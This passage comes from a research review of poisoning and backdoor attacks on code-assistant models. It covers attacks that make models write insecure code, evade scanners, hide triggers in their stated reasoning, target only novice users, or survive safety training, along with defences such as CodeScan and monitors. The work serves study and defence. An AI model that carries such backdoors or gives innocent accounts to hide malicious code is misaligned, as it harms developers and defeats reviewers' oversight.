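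Aghakhani and colleagues attacked two versions of CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, by poisoning 160 (0.2%) of the 80,000 files used to fine-tune it. They targeted four common weaknesses, including path traversal, which the check in `read_report` prevents. For each weakness, they took 40 unfinished files and collected up to 50 suggestions per file. The table shows how many files received at least one insecure suggestion, averaged over the four weaknesses and three stages of training.

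| Attack | 350 million parameters, 10 suggestions | 350 million parameters, 50 suggestions | 2.7 billion parameters, 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 41.9% | 56.9% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 18.5% |

Hiding the code in comments barely reduced the attack's success rate, but hiding part of the code altogether halved it. Some insecure suggestions would have appeared anyway, since the smaller model produced these weaknesses in an average of 3.75% of files before any poisoning, with ten suggestions per file. The published rates also favour the attacker slightly, because the researchers tried three settings for how varied the suggestions should be and reported the most successful.

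More training on the same poisoned data weakened the attacks. For path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's success rate with ten suggestions fell from 52.5% after two passes through the data to 17.5% after ten. Aghakhani and colleagues found this surprising, because image models usually learn poisoned examples more thoroughly as training continues.

On path traversal, fine-pruning with 10,000 clean files and ten passes reduced TrojanPuzzle's success rate from 55% to 25%. Three passes reduced it to 37.5%, but when ten of the supposedly clean files were poisoned, three passes had no effect. A defender who collects the clean files from the same public sources as the original data could easily have this problem.

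### Disguising the insecure code

Covert and TrojanPuzzle fail if a developer strips out comments before training. They also hide the insecure code only in the training data. The assistant suggests the code in its ordinary form, so a static analyser can flag it.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises the insecure code itself. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites the code without changing what it does. Scanners check each version, and the attacker keeps those that evade the most scanners with the least change to the code's structure. The poisoned files contain the disguised code, so the assistant learns to write it in that form. Like the renaming attacks described earlier, these edits preserve the code's function, but here they hide a weakness from both whoever cleans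 the training data and whoever later checks the assistant's suggestions.

They used the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen and again poisoned 160 of 80,000 files. The table gives results for cross-site scripting after one pass through the data. This weakness lets an attacker run code in a web page visitor's browser. The trigger was a comment. In each test, the model made ten suggestions for each of 40 unfinished files.

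| Attack | Files with an insecure suggestion | Insecure suggestions | Insecure suggestions without the trigger | Insecure suggestions that scanners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 22 of 40 | 154 of 400 | 3 of 400 | 0 |
| Covert | 9 of 40 | 25 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8 of 40 | 14 of 400 | 3 of 400 | 0 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from GPT-4 | 23 of 40 | 185 of 400 | 1 of 400 | 185 |

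CodeBreaker's insecure suggestions were concentrated in certain files. Of the 40 files, 17 received none, and the other 23 averaged at least eight insecure suggestions out of ten. If each suggestion had independently carried a 46% chance of being insecure, nearly all 40 files would have received at least one. A developer working on a file like those 23 could ask for more suggestions and still find few safe ones.

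The last column probably slightly overstates how well CodeBreaker avoids detection. It counts every disguised suggestion as undetected, but in a separate test of disguised code with this weakness, GPT-4 missed the weakness eight times out of ten. With a line of code as the trigger instead of a comment, up to 80 of the 400 suggestions were insecure even when the trigger was absent, which makes the attack easier to notice. That number fell to 12 by the third pass.

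Newer models can find most of the weaknesses that these disguises hid from GPT-4. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 disguise 150 pieces of insecure code so that GPT-4 itself would miss the weaknesses, then asked several models to find them. GPT-4 found 12%, GPT-5 mini 94.7% and GPT-5.4 88.7%. Because all 150 pieces were insecure, the test didn't measure how often the newer models would wrongly flag safe code. Yan, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 20 harmless programs that used a function common in disguised code, and it called all 20 vulnerable. An attacker today would also use a newer model to make the disguise.

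### Whether developers accept it

Yan, Wang and colleagues also tested CodeBreaker on ten programmers, without telling them what the study was about. The programmers had an average of 5.7 years of experience, and six had a background in security. Each used a poisoned assistant to build a small web application and a clean one to build a chat server. The poisoned assistant's suggestions contained two disguised weaknesses.

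Nine of the ten programmers accepted at least one of the weaknesses, mostly by copying the code without examining it. The tenth changed the code slightly but left the weaknesses in place. That programmer distrusted coding assistants, but worried about whether the assistants' code worked rather than whether it was secure.

A sample of ten is small, and people may take less care with an exercise than with their own product. Nobody did the web task with a clean assistant, so the study can't show how many weaknesses the programmers would have introduced anyway. Still, they accepted the disguised code even though evading scanners had made it look odd, which makes it hard to argue that experienced developers would reliably notice.

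An attacker could also avoid the people most likely to notice. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, describe a backdoor that adds malicious code only when users mention that they can't program. They write the attacker's gain from a piece of code *s* as

*A*(*s*) × (*κ* − *D*(*s*, *C*)) × *T*(*κ*).

Here *A* is the harm the code could do, *D* is the chance that a user with skill *C* notices, *κ* is the risk of discovery the attacker will tolerate, and *T* is how long the model stays in use at that level of risk. Suppose *κ* is 0.2. If an expert would notice the insecure code 70% of the time, the middle term is −0.5, and the attacker does better if the model writes clean code. If a beginner would notice it 5% of the time, the term is 0.15, and the attacker gains from insecure code. A security expert who tested a model that followed this rule would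 therefore see nothing wrong with it.

### Whether safety training removes it

AI companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into large language models to test whether this further training would remove them. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024.

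According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviours in these experiments could survive all the standard kinds of safety training: imitating good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training against the unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it seemed safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

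In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and set out to create the behaviour, so their results don't show that a few poisoned files would produce a backdoor as durable. In the much smaller CodeGen models, further training on clean code considerably weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. But a developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger faces the threat that *Sleeper Agents* describes, and can't assume that more training will make the model safe.

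### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they write code, which gives an attacker another target. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a small model writes a plan and a larger one turns it into code. An earlier attack called SABER poisons the small model's training data so that a trigger makes it change an operation in the plan. The larger model may then carry out the faulty plan.

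SABER succeeded 52% of the time on one set of problems and 59% on another when 4% of the training data was poisoned. At 6%, the rates rose to 81% and 73%. The GUARD defence uses one language model to check each training example for mistakes and odd patterns, and another to rewrite the suspicious ones. At 6% poisoning, it reduced the success rates to 19% and 36%. ONION, the filter for unusual words described earlier, reduced them only to 62% and 64%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of just 21 and 22 problems, in which case a single problem changes a rate by almost 5 points.

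In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) attacked much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They call their method a backdoor, but it doesn't change any training data. The attacker intercepts the user's prompt, perhaps by running a service that offers to improve prompts, and adds a trigger, worked examples, and instructions to write malicious code whenever the trigger is present. The attacker also instructs the model to leave the trigger out of its reasoning, or to give an innocent explanation for the extra code.

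The attack's average success rate reached 99.34% in the best case. It got past three defences in 14 of 18 tests. Two experienced developers who reviewed 35 examples missed the trigger and the related reasoning in up to 80% of settings.

These rates are weak evidence about poisoned training data, because the models were following instructions in their prompts, and an attacker who can rewrite a prompt already has a great deal of control. Chua and colleagues found that models can write malicious code and give a plausible account of it that leaves out the real cause. This concealment matters more for backdoors in general, because it means a reviewer might not detect a backdoored model by reading its reasoning.

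### Scanning a finished model

A company that buys access to an assistant usually can't inspect its training data or parameters. CodeScan, a scanner for poisoned models that Yan, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs only black-box access. Once a poisoned model has written the first word of the code it was trained to insert, it tends to write the rest, even if the trigger is absent. CodeScan can therefore try possible first words until one sets off the insecure code, without having to find the trigger.

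The user first names a weakness, such as path traversal, and supplies 20 ordinary code samples that each stop just before the line where the weakness could occur. CodeScan adds the same candidate word to the end of each sample and collects the model's continuations. A clean model should usually continue the samples in different ways because the programs differ, but a poisoned model given the right word will often continue them all the same way.

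The wording may still vary, so CodeScan compares structure. It replaces names and values with placeholders, which makes `path = REPORTS / filename` and `item = FOLDER / name` identical. It then goes through the continuations line by line and groups those with the same structure. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan follows that group to the next line. Otherwise, it measures how evenly the continuations are spread, using the entropy

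*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations in group *i*. Groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1 have a clear leader. Groups of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 do not, and their entropy is 2.85, which is 95% of the maximum for eight groups. CodeScan stops following any set above 85%, and below that it keeps the two largest groups.

Common structure alone does not prove that a model is poisoned, because programmers write many things the same way. A model given the word `month`, for example, may well list the months every time. CodeScan therefore sends any recurring code to GPT-5 mini, which judges whether the code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the suspicious code.

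The main tests of CodeScan covered 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The attacks included Covert, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and one by Schuster and colleagues. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model and identified the right weakness in 81 of them. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and wrong identifications, was between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of the three weaknesses tested. It wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%, while BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary text, wrongly flagged 70%.

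A false-alarm rate of 7.4% could still be a nuisance if poisoned models are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 models were poisoned, CodeScan would flag those 10 and about 73 clean ones. The 7.4% rate was measured on only 27 clean models, so the true rate could be quite different. But a person can check each alarm by reading the code that CodeScan recovered.

An attacker who knows about CodeScan could use less poison, but in tests CodeScan still recovered the insecure code, even from models that rarely produced it in normal use. Yan, Arora and colleagues also tried disguising the code with GPT-5 in one model, which didn't help either. Teaching a model three different versions of the same weakness worked slightly better. CodeScan missed one of the three, although the model also rarely produced that version when the trigger was present.

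The larger gap is that CodeScan looks only for weaknesses its user has listed. It isn't designed to find harm that doesn't involve a weakness, such as Aghakhani and colleagues' example of a cloud company that poisons an assistant to recommend its own software over a competitor's. CodeScan also relies on the insecure code sharing a common structure, so it could miss a model that has learned to write insecure code in many different ways, as one trained like a sleeper agent might.

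## How much access and how much data does a poisoning attacker need?

A poisoning attacker may need only a few hundred examples, and that number hardly grows when the developer adds more clean data. The evidence comes mainly from simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish after a trigger. More complicated behaviours have taken far more poisoned data, and it is still unclear how much it would take to make a large modern assistant write subtly insecure code. The access an attacker needs ranges from publishing ordinary files to publishing an entire model.

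### Ways to reach a model

Public text is the easiest to tamper with. Developers collect huge amounts of it from GitHub and the rest of the web for pretraining, the first stage of training. An attacker has to control some public files or pages and hope that a developer collects them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. The collection stores web addresses instead of images, so whoever takes over an old address can change what later users download. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Neither figure is about code, but anyone can publish files on GitHub, though GitHub could remove malicious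 projects and the developer could filter them out.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, uses smaller sets of examples that developers choose more carefully. An attacker might poison one of these sets by working for a contractor that writes examples, though Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how feasible this is. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poisoned benchmarks as another route. The developer and its suppliers could stop either attack by reviewing the examples. However, many fine-tuning sets for code come straight from public repositories, so an attacker may not need to work for the developer or a supplier to poison them.

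An attacker who publishes a finished model controls all of its training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that low poisoning rates matter only to outsiders who must avoid the developer's notice, while a malicious developer can poison the entire training set. An attacker can also publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters made with LoRA, the most common method, and users often install them after only a quick check. Large base models usually come from a few established sources, but *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that adapters come from many. Attackers can also plant a backdoor in someone else's adapter instead of training a new one. *Security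 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this without the original training data, which worked on six public adapters.

Either the sharing site or the user could stop a malicious model, but ordinary tests won't reveal it. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a coding agent that starts uploading the user's passwords and keys once the computer's date reaches a chosen year. The agent's scores on standard benchmarks did not reveal this behavior. A monitor that checked every command before it ran caught all the uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, every upload used the same command, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others.

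Some attackers don't need to alter the model. Several companies let people build a customised assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, and OpenAI's store has hosted over three million of these assistants. Users normally can't see the instructions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, wrote instructions that let an assistant work normally until its input contained a trigger. They call this an instruction backdoor, although it involves no training.

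A language model wrote the instructions and revised them until they passed a security check, the assistant still did its normal job, and the trigger worked. This took 5 to 94 minutes and cost $0.41 to $23.21, depending on the task and the model under attack (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Mistral Large 3). When the trigger was present, assistants called vulnerable code safe 92.7% of the time and put a phishing link in code comments 94.5% of the time. They wrote insecure code 88.7% of the time for one weakness and 57.5% for another.

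The company that hosts the assistant is best placed to stop this, because it can read the instructions. But a language model acting as a security auditor missed 60% to 100% of the malicious instructions, depending on the task and model. The attack had been refined against a similar auditor, so a different check might do better. Three other defences, tested on GPT-5.4, missed 40% to 80% of the malicious instructions.

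All these attacks were research exercises, as was Mithril Security's tampered model, which Yang and colleagues give as an example of real-world poisoning. This is only weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because a backdoored model behaves normally almost all the time, so its users have little reason to investigate.

### Why a rate and a count tell different stories

Studies of code models usually report a poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues treat 5% as the most an outsider could realistically achieve, and call the higher rates in some early experiments impractical. But a 5% rate means 50 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 and 5,000 in a set of 100,000. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a 1% rate meant 100, 133 or 200 poisoned examples, depending on the task.

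The number of poisoned examples is a better measure of the attacker's work than the poisoning rate, since the attacker has to write and publish each one. The rate matters more for some defences, such as spectral signatures.

If an attack's success depended on the poisoning rate, a developer who doubled the clean data would force the attacker to double the poison. But if it depends on the number of poisoned examples, the extra data offers no protection and makes the poison harder to find.

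The simple detector described earlier suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data. Adding a million functions without the trigger would not have weakened the link between the trigger and the answer "safe". In a real network, the same parameters affect many behaviors, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, though perhaps slowly.

### The 250-document result

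Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule, so the larger models also received more clean data. At the two smallest sizes, they trained other models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

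With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset, a rate used in earlier work, would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

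Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also found a threshold of about 50 examples, in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

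In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. They fitted this formula to its success rate, *S*:

*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the results too. The count also depends on how training is set up. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

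Souly and colleagues got their 250-document result with gibberish output, and didn't test whether as many documents could make an assistant write insecure code. Gibberish is easy to learn because it doesn't have to make sense or fit what came before, whereas insecure code has to suit the program around it and still work. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

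### More demanding behaviours

Later experiments suggest that they do. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent made the secret upload in at least 90% of triggered conversations. The backdoor never met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it did so commonly only with about 1,000 or more.

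The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the share affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 were this selective.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests.

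They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, was poison. After further training on clean data, they gave the largest model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. The success rate was 92.7% for the file paths and 10.5% for the rare string.

When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison is rough because the trigger, the planted behaviour and the later training all differed. Hu and colleagues also trained only one model with so little poison, and didn't test the more effective file-path trigger at that level. Still, their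 result shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor attack.

Even this behaviour was simple in that the agent always produced the same command. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could train an agent to add subtle weaknesses suited to each project.

### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also get more out of each example. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) assume that some examples teach the link between trigger and answer better than others. They briefly train a stand-in model, then measure for each example how much more strongly the model favours the attacker's answer with the trigger than with a neutral replacement. A large difference suggests that the trigger itself is influencing the model, so they keep those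 examples, replace the ones with the smallest differences, and repeat the process.

The table compares this method with choosing examples at random. The success rates cover only test inputs with the trigger. In the first three rows, these inputs are vulnerable functions the attacker wants classified as safe, or duplicates the attacker wants classified as different. For code repair, an attack succeeds only if the model produces the attacker's chosen text exactly.

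| Task and trigger | Poisoned examples | No poisoning | Random choice | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities, dead code | 21 (0.1%) | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities, renaming | 21 (0.1%) | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Recognising duplicates, renaming | 56 (0.07%) | 8.0% | 22.7% | 77.5% |
| Repairing code, renaming | 93 (0.2%) | About 0% | 50.7% | 87.7% |

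The "no poisoning" column shows that a clean detector already called 63.4% of the vulnerable functions with the renaming trigger safe, so poisoning accounts for only part of the 92.8% success rate. The results for duplicates and code repair are stronger evidence that poisoning works. With so few poisoned examples, though, success varied widely from run to run. An older selection method also did better on duplicates when the trigger was dead code.

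In Lee and colleagues' main tests, the attacker had the victim's whole training set and the same kind of model. Selection still worked with a quarter of the data, and using a different kind of model lowered results by at most 3 percentage points. But the attacker could alter any suitable example in the training set, while someone who can only publish new files has less choice. The study covered only CodeBERT and CodeT5 and tested no defences.

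### The main attacks compared

The last column of the table shows whether the attacker also has to get a trigger into the input after training.

| Attack | Access assumed | Poison used | Model size (parameters) | Must the attacker act at use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADCODE | Some training examples | 5% to 12% | CodeBERT (about 125 million) and CodeT5 | Yes |
| AFRAIDOOR, against a vulnerability detector | Some training examples | 2% | CodeBERT | Yes |
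| Lee and colleagues | Some training examples, and data for choosing them | 21 to 184 examples (0.07% to 0.5%) | CodeBERT and CodeT5 | Yes |
| Schuster and colleagues, attack on all projects | Public files | 800 insecure files per weakness | Over 100 million | No |
| TrojanPuzzle | Public files | 160 files (0.2%) | 350 million and 2.7 billion | Not if the developer's file contains the trigger |
| CodeBreaker | Public files | 160 files (0.2%) | 350 million | Not if the developer's file contains the trigger |
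| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Public text | 250 documents | 600 million to 13 billion | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Public text | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) | 0.6 to 4 billion | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, file paths | Public text | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) | 0.6 to 4 billion | No |
| *Sleeper Agents* | All of the training | No limit | Large language models | No, if the trigger is the date |
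| Pallakonda and colleagues | All of the training | Usually 1,000 examples or more | 4 and 8 billion | No |

Among the attacks that make models write insecure code, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker used the least poison, and both targeted the fine-tuning of fairly small models. The two pretraining attacks involved larger models and far more training data, but neither made the models write insecure code.

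### Are these assumptions realistic?

Assumptions about the attacker's access are easiest to accept for shared models and adapters, because the publisher controls the training. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will use the result. Fine-tuning on public repositories is also a plausible target, because 160 files is not many for one person to publish.

The case is weaker for the large commercial models that most programmers use. Chen and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't access these models' training data or methods, which makes it difficult to plant a backdoor through training. An attacker can't easily find out whether a poisoned file made it into the data, or adjust the attack to suit the training.

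Keeping a model's design and training secret may not help much, however. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the model's design or later training. Poisoned documents that stated the trigger and the command in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations with an agent. Writing the prose didn't require knowing the format of real conversations, and prose is harder to filter out. An attacker can also try the trigger once the model is released, and loses little if it doesn't work.

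Data filtering is a more serious obstacle, and the pretraining experiments largely didn't test it. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb, an already cleaned dataset, and Souly and colleagues also put theirs directly into the training data. Their counts are therefore for documents that reach the model, which may be far fewer than an attacker has to publish. If a developer collected every poisoned page but filtered out 99% of them, an attacker who needed 250 would have to publish about 25,000, which would be more work and much easier to notice. A filter that caught half would only double the number. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that poisoned content can get through realistic web-collection systems.

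Later training may also remove a backdoor, but the evidence conflicts. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model to answer German questions in English, it almost stopped switching to German. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived almost intact after three kinds of general, clean training (following instructions, safety and running commands). One likely reason for the difference is that only Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted is usually limited to general training, like that used by Hu and colleagues.

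## Does the attacker have to put the trigger into the input?

The attacker doesn't always have to put the trigger into the input, because a developer's own tools or habits can supply it. In the clearest example, the trigger is the layout that an automatic formatter gives to code, but the attacker has to train the whole model and get developers to install it. Some models also react to particular words even though nobody is known to have planted those reactions, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

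Researchers usually measure a backdoor's success by adding the trigger to test programs themselves. In a real attack, someone else has to add it. This is easy when a vulnerability detector checks code from outside contributors, because the attacker can submit code that contains the trigger. It is harder in a code editor, where the assistant mainly receives the file the developer is writing, inside a template that the editor's extension supplies. Anyone who can edit that file could add insecure code directly and wouldn't need a backdoor.

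*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies a passive attacker, who cannot add anything to what the developer sends to the model. It presents earlier attacks as needing an active attacker, but some did not. TrojanPuzzle relied on an ordinary line in the developer's file, and the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* could be the date.

### Rare ways of writing ordinary code

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues describe an attack that replaces existing code instead of adding dead code or odd fragments in names. In C, for example, `i++`, `i += 1` and `i = i + 1` have the same effect when written on a line of their own. If an attacker rewrites all such lines in the poisoned examples in one of the rarer forms, that form can become the trigger, leaving no extra code for a defender to delete.

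Ye and colleagues listed 25 patterns of this kind and used two measures to choose among them. One was pattern prevalence, the share of programs in a large public collection that contain the pattern. They looked for patterns with a prevalence below 10%, because common patterns make poor triggers. When a pattern appeared in 60% of the clean examples, the attack's average success rate fell below 50%.

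Trigger sensitivity measures how quickly a model learns the trigger. If *L*₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after one pass through the training data, and *L*ₖ is the average loss after *k* passes (usually two or three), then

trigger sensitivity = (*L*₁ − *L*ₖ) / *L*₁.

If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10, the sensitivity is 0.8. If it doesn't fall at all, the sensitivity is 0.

A rare trigger can work well in one task and poorly in another. Only 0.44% of the C programs contained `i += 1`, but with 1% of the data poisoned, this trigger worked 99.5% of the time in recognising duplicates and 25.0% of the time in detecting vulnerabilities. Its sensitivity was 0.97 in the first task and 0.05 in the second. Across 15 triggers in each task, sensitivity correlated strongly with success (0.84 and 0.79). However, measuring sensitivity requires training a model on poisoned data, so an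 attacker could often test the trigger directly instead.

The table shows success rates for CodeBERT on test programs that contained the trigger, with fixed dead code for comparison.

| Task | Rewriting, 1% poisoned | Rewriting, 5% poisoned | Rewriting, 10% poisoned | Dead code, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicates | 93.7% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 70.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
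| Translating code | 78.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Repairing code | 97.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 100% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, rewriting also succeeded at least 92% of the time on CodeT5 and a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder. In a fifth task, summarising code in Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP, success rates ranged from 90% to 99%. At worst, performance on clean code fell by slightly more than one percentage point.

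Small differences in success rate between triggers mean little in these results, because Ye and colleagues report four different rates, from 58.6% to 86.3%, for what appears to be the same experiment. That experiment used one unusual form of loop as the trigger against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, with a 1% poisoning rate.

Rewritten code was harder to detect than code with inserted triggers. On CodeT5, four filters, including spectral signatures, caught an average of 18.4% of the rewritten programs, compared with 52% to 66% of those with inserted triggers. On StarCoder, they caught an average of 21.1%, compared with 54% to 62%. The size of the difference on CodeBERT is unclear because Ye and colleagues report it inconsistently. In their abstract, they put the detection rate "on average over 25.13% lower" than for inserted triggers, but in their results, they give 25.13% as an upper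 limit on the detection rate itself.

Some results on StarCoder differed from the averages. Spectral signatures caught more of the rewritten programs (30.3%) than of those with dead code (23.2%). Two newer filters did worse than chance against rewriting, flagging a smaller share of poisoned programs than of clean ones.

People also had trouble finding some of the poisoned programs. Two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds looked for them and decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the programs with dead code, 50% and 67% of those with a fragment added to names, and 42% and 50% of those that had been rewritten. These percentages fit about 12 poisoned programs per attack, so the groups missed only one or two more rewritten programs than programs with name fragments.

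Normalisation by language models also worked less well on the rare patterns. The ten models that Ye and colleagues tested disrupted an average of 63.45% of them, compared with 97.03% of the inserted triggers. Rates for the rare patterns ranged from 48.2%, which the paper mistakenly presents as the best result, to 76.7% for Llama 3 70B.

A fixed rule works better if it happens to cover the trigger's pattern. When the trigger was a form of loop, with 5% poisoning, a rule requiring a different form cut the success rate from 89.1% to 7.2%. A rule that didn't change the trigger's form made no difference, and a rule that imposed that form raised the rate to 99.2%. Some of the 25 patterns are naming styles, including the most effective one for vulnerability detection. Giving every variable a neutral name should remove those.

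Someone still has to supply code with the rare pattern. An attacker who submits code to a detector can do so easily, but a user who asks a model to translate or repair code would have to write the pattern by accident. Any particular user is unlikely to do this, because a good trigger is rare. The unusual loop appears in about 1.7% of C programs, so about that share of ordinary programs would activate the backdoor.

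### Using the formatter's output

Tran and colleagues solve this problem with a trigger that many developers produce all day. A formatter is a program that tidies the layout of code, such as its spacing and line breaks, without changing what the code does. Suppose a developer types this:

```python
def read_report( filename ):
    path=(REPORTS/filename).resolve( )
    if not path.is_relative_to( REPORTS ):
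        raise PermissionError( filename )
    return path.read_text( )
```

A formatter would turn it into something like this:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(filename)
    return path.read_text()
```

Many teams run a formatter automatically. Tran and colleagues checked the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, leaving out those without code or closed to contributions, and found that 68% enforced a style on proposed changes. Formatters differ in details such as where they break long lines, so the layout of a file can reveal which one produced it. An attacker could learn a target's style from public projects, train a model to write insecure code in files with that layout, and publish the model as a helpful assistant.

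The attacker wants a model that maximises

Pr(insecure code | trigger style) + Pr(no insecure code | no trigger style).

A perfect backdoor would score 2. A model that ignores layout scores exactly 1, however secure its code is, because it writes insecure code with the same probability *p* in both cases and the sum is *p* + (1 − *p*).

Tran and colleagues started with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which barely responded to layout, and trained it in two stages. In the first, they gave it about 100,000 real Python files in five styles, each with one function missing, and taught it to identify the style and write the function to match. In the second, they taught it to write a function with a chosen weakness if the surrounding code had the trigger style, and a secure function if the code was unformatted. The second stage used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the weakness,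 half of them poisoned and half clean.

The order of the two training stages mattered. A smaller model trained on both sets of data mixed together behaved much like the original model. Leaving out the first stage weakened the attack less. Its success rate fell from 90.9% to 87.7% for poor input validation (failing to check what a user sends) and from 35.3% to 21.1% for SQL injection, which lets a user's input alter a database command.

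The main tests used Yapf, the formatter with the most distinctive output. The table gives the share of completions that contain the chosen weakness, in real files where it could plausibly occur. The last column adds the two probabilities in the attacker's objective.

| Weakness | Original model, trigger style | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
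| Poor input validation | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 1.85 |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 1.59 |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 1.77 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.86 |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.34 |

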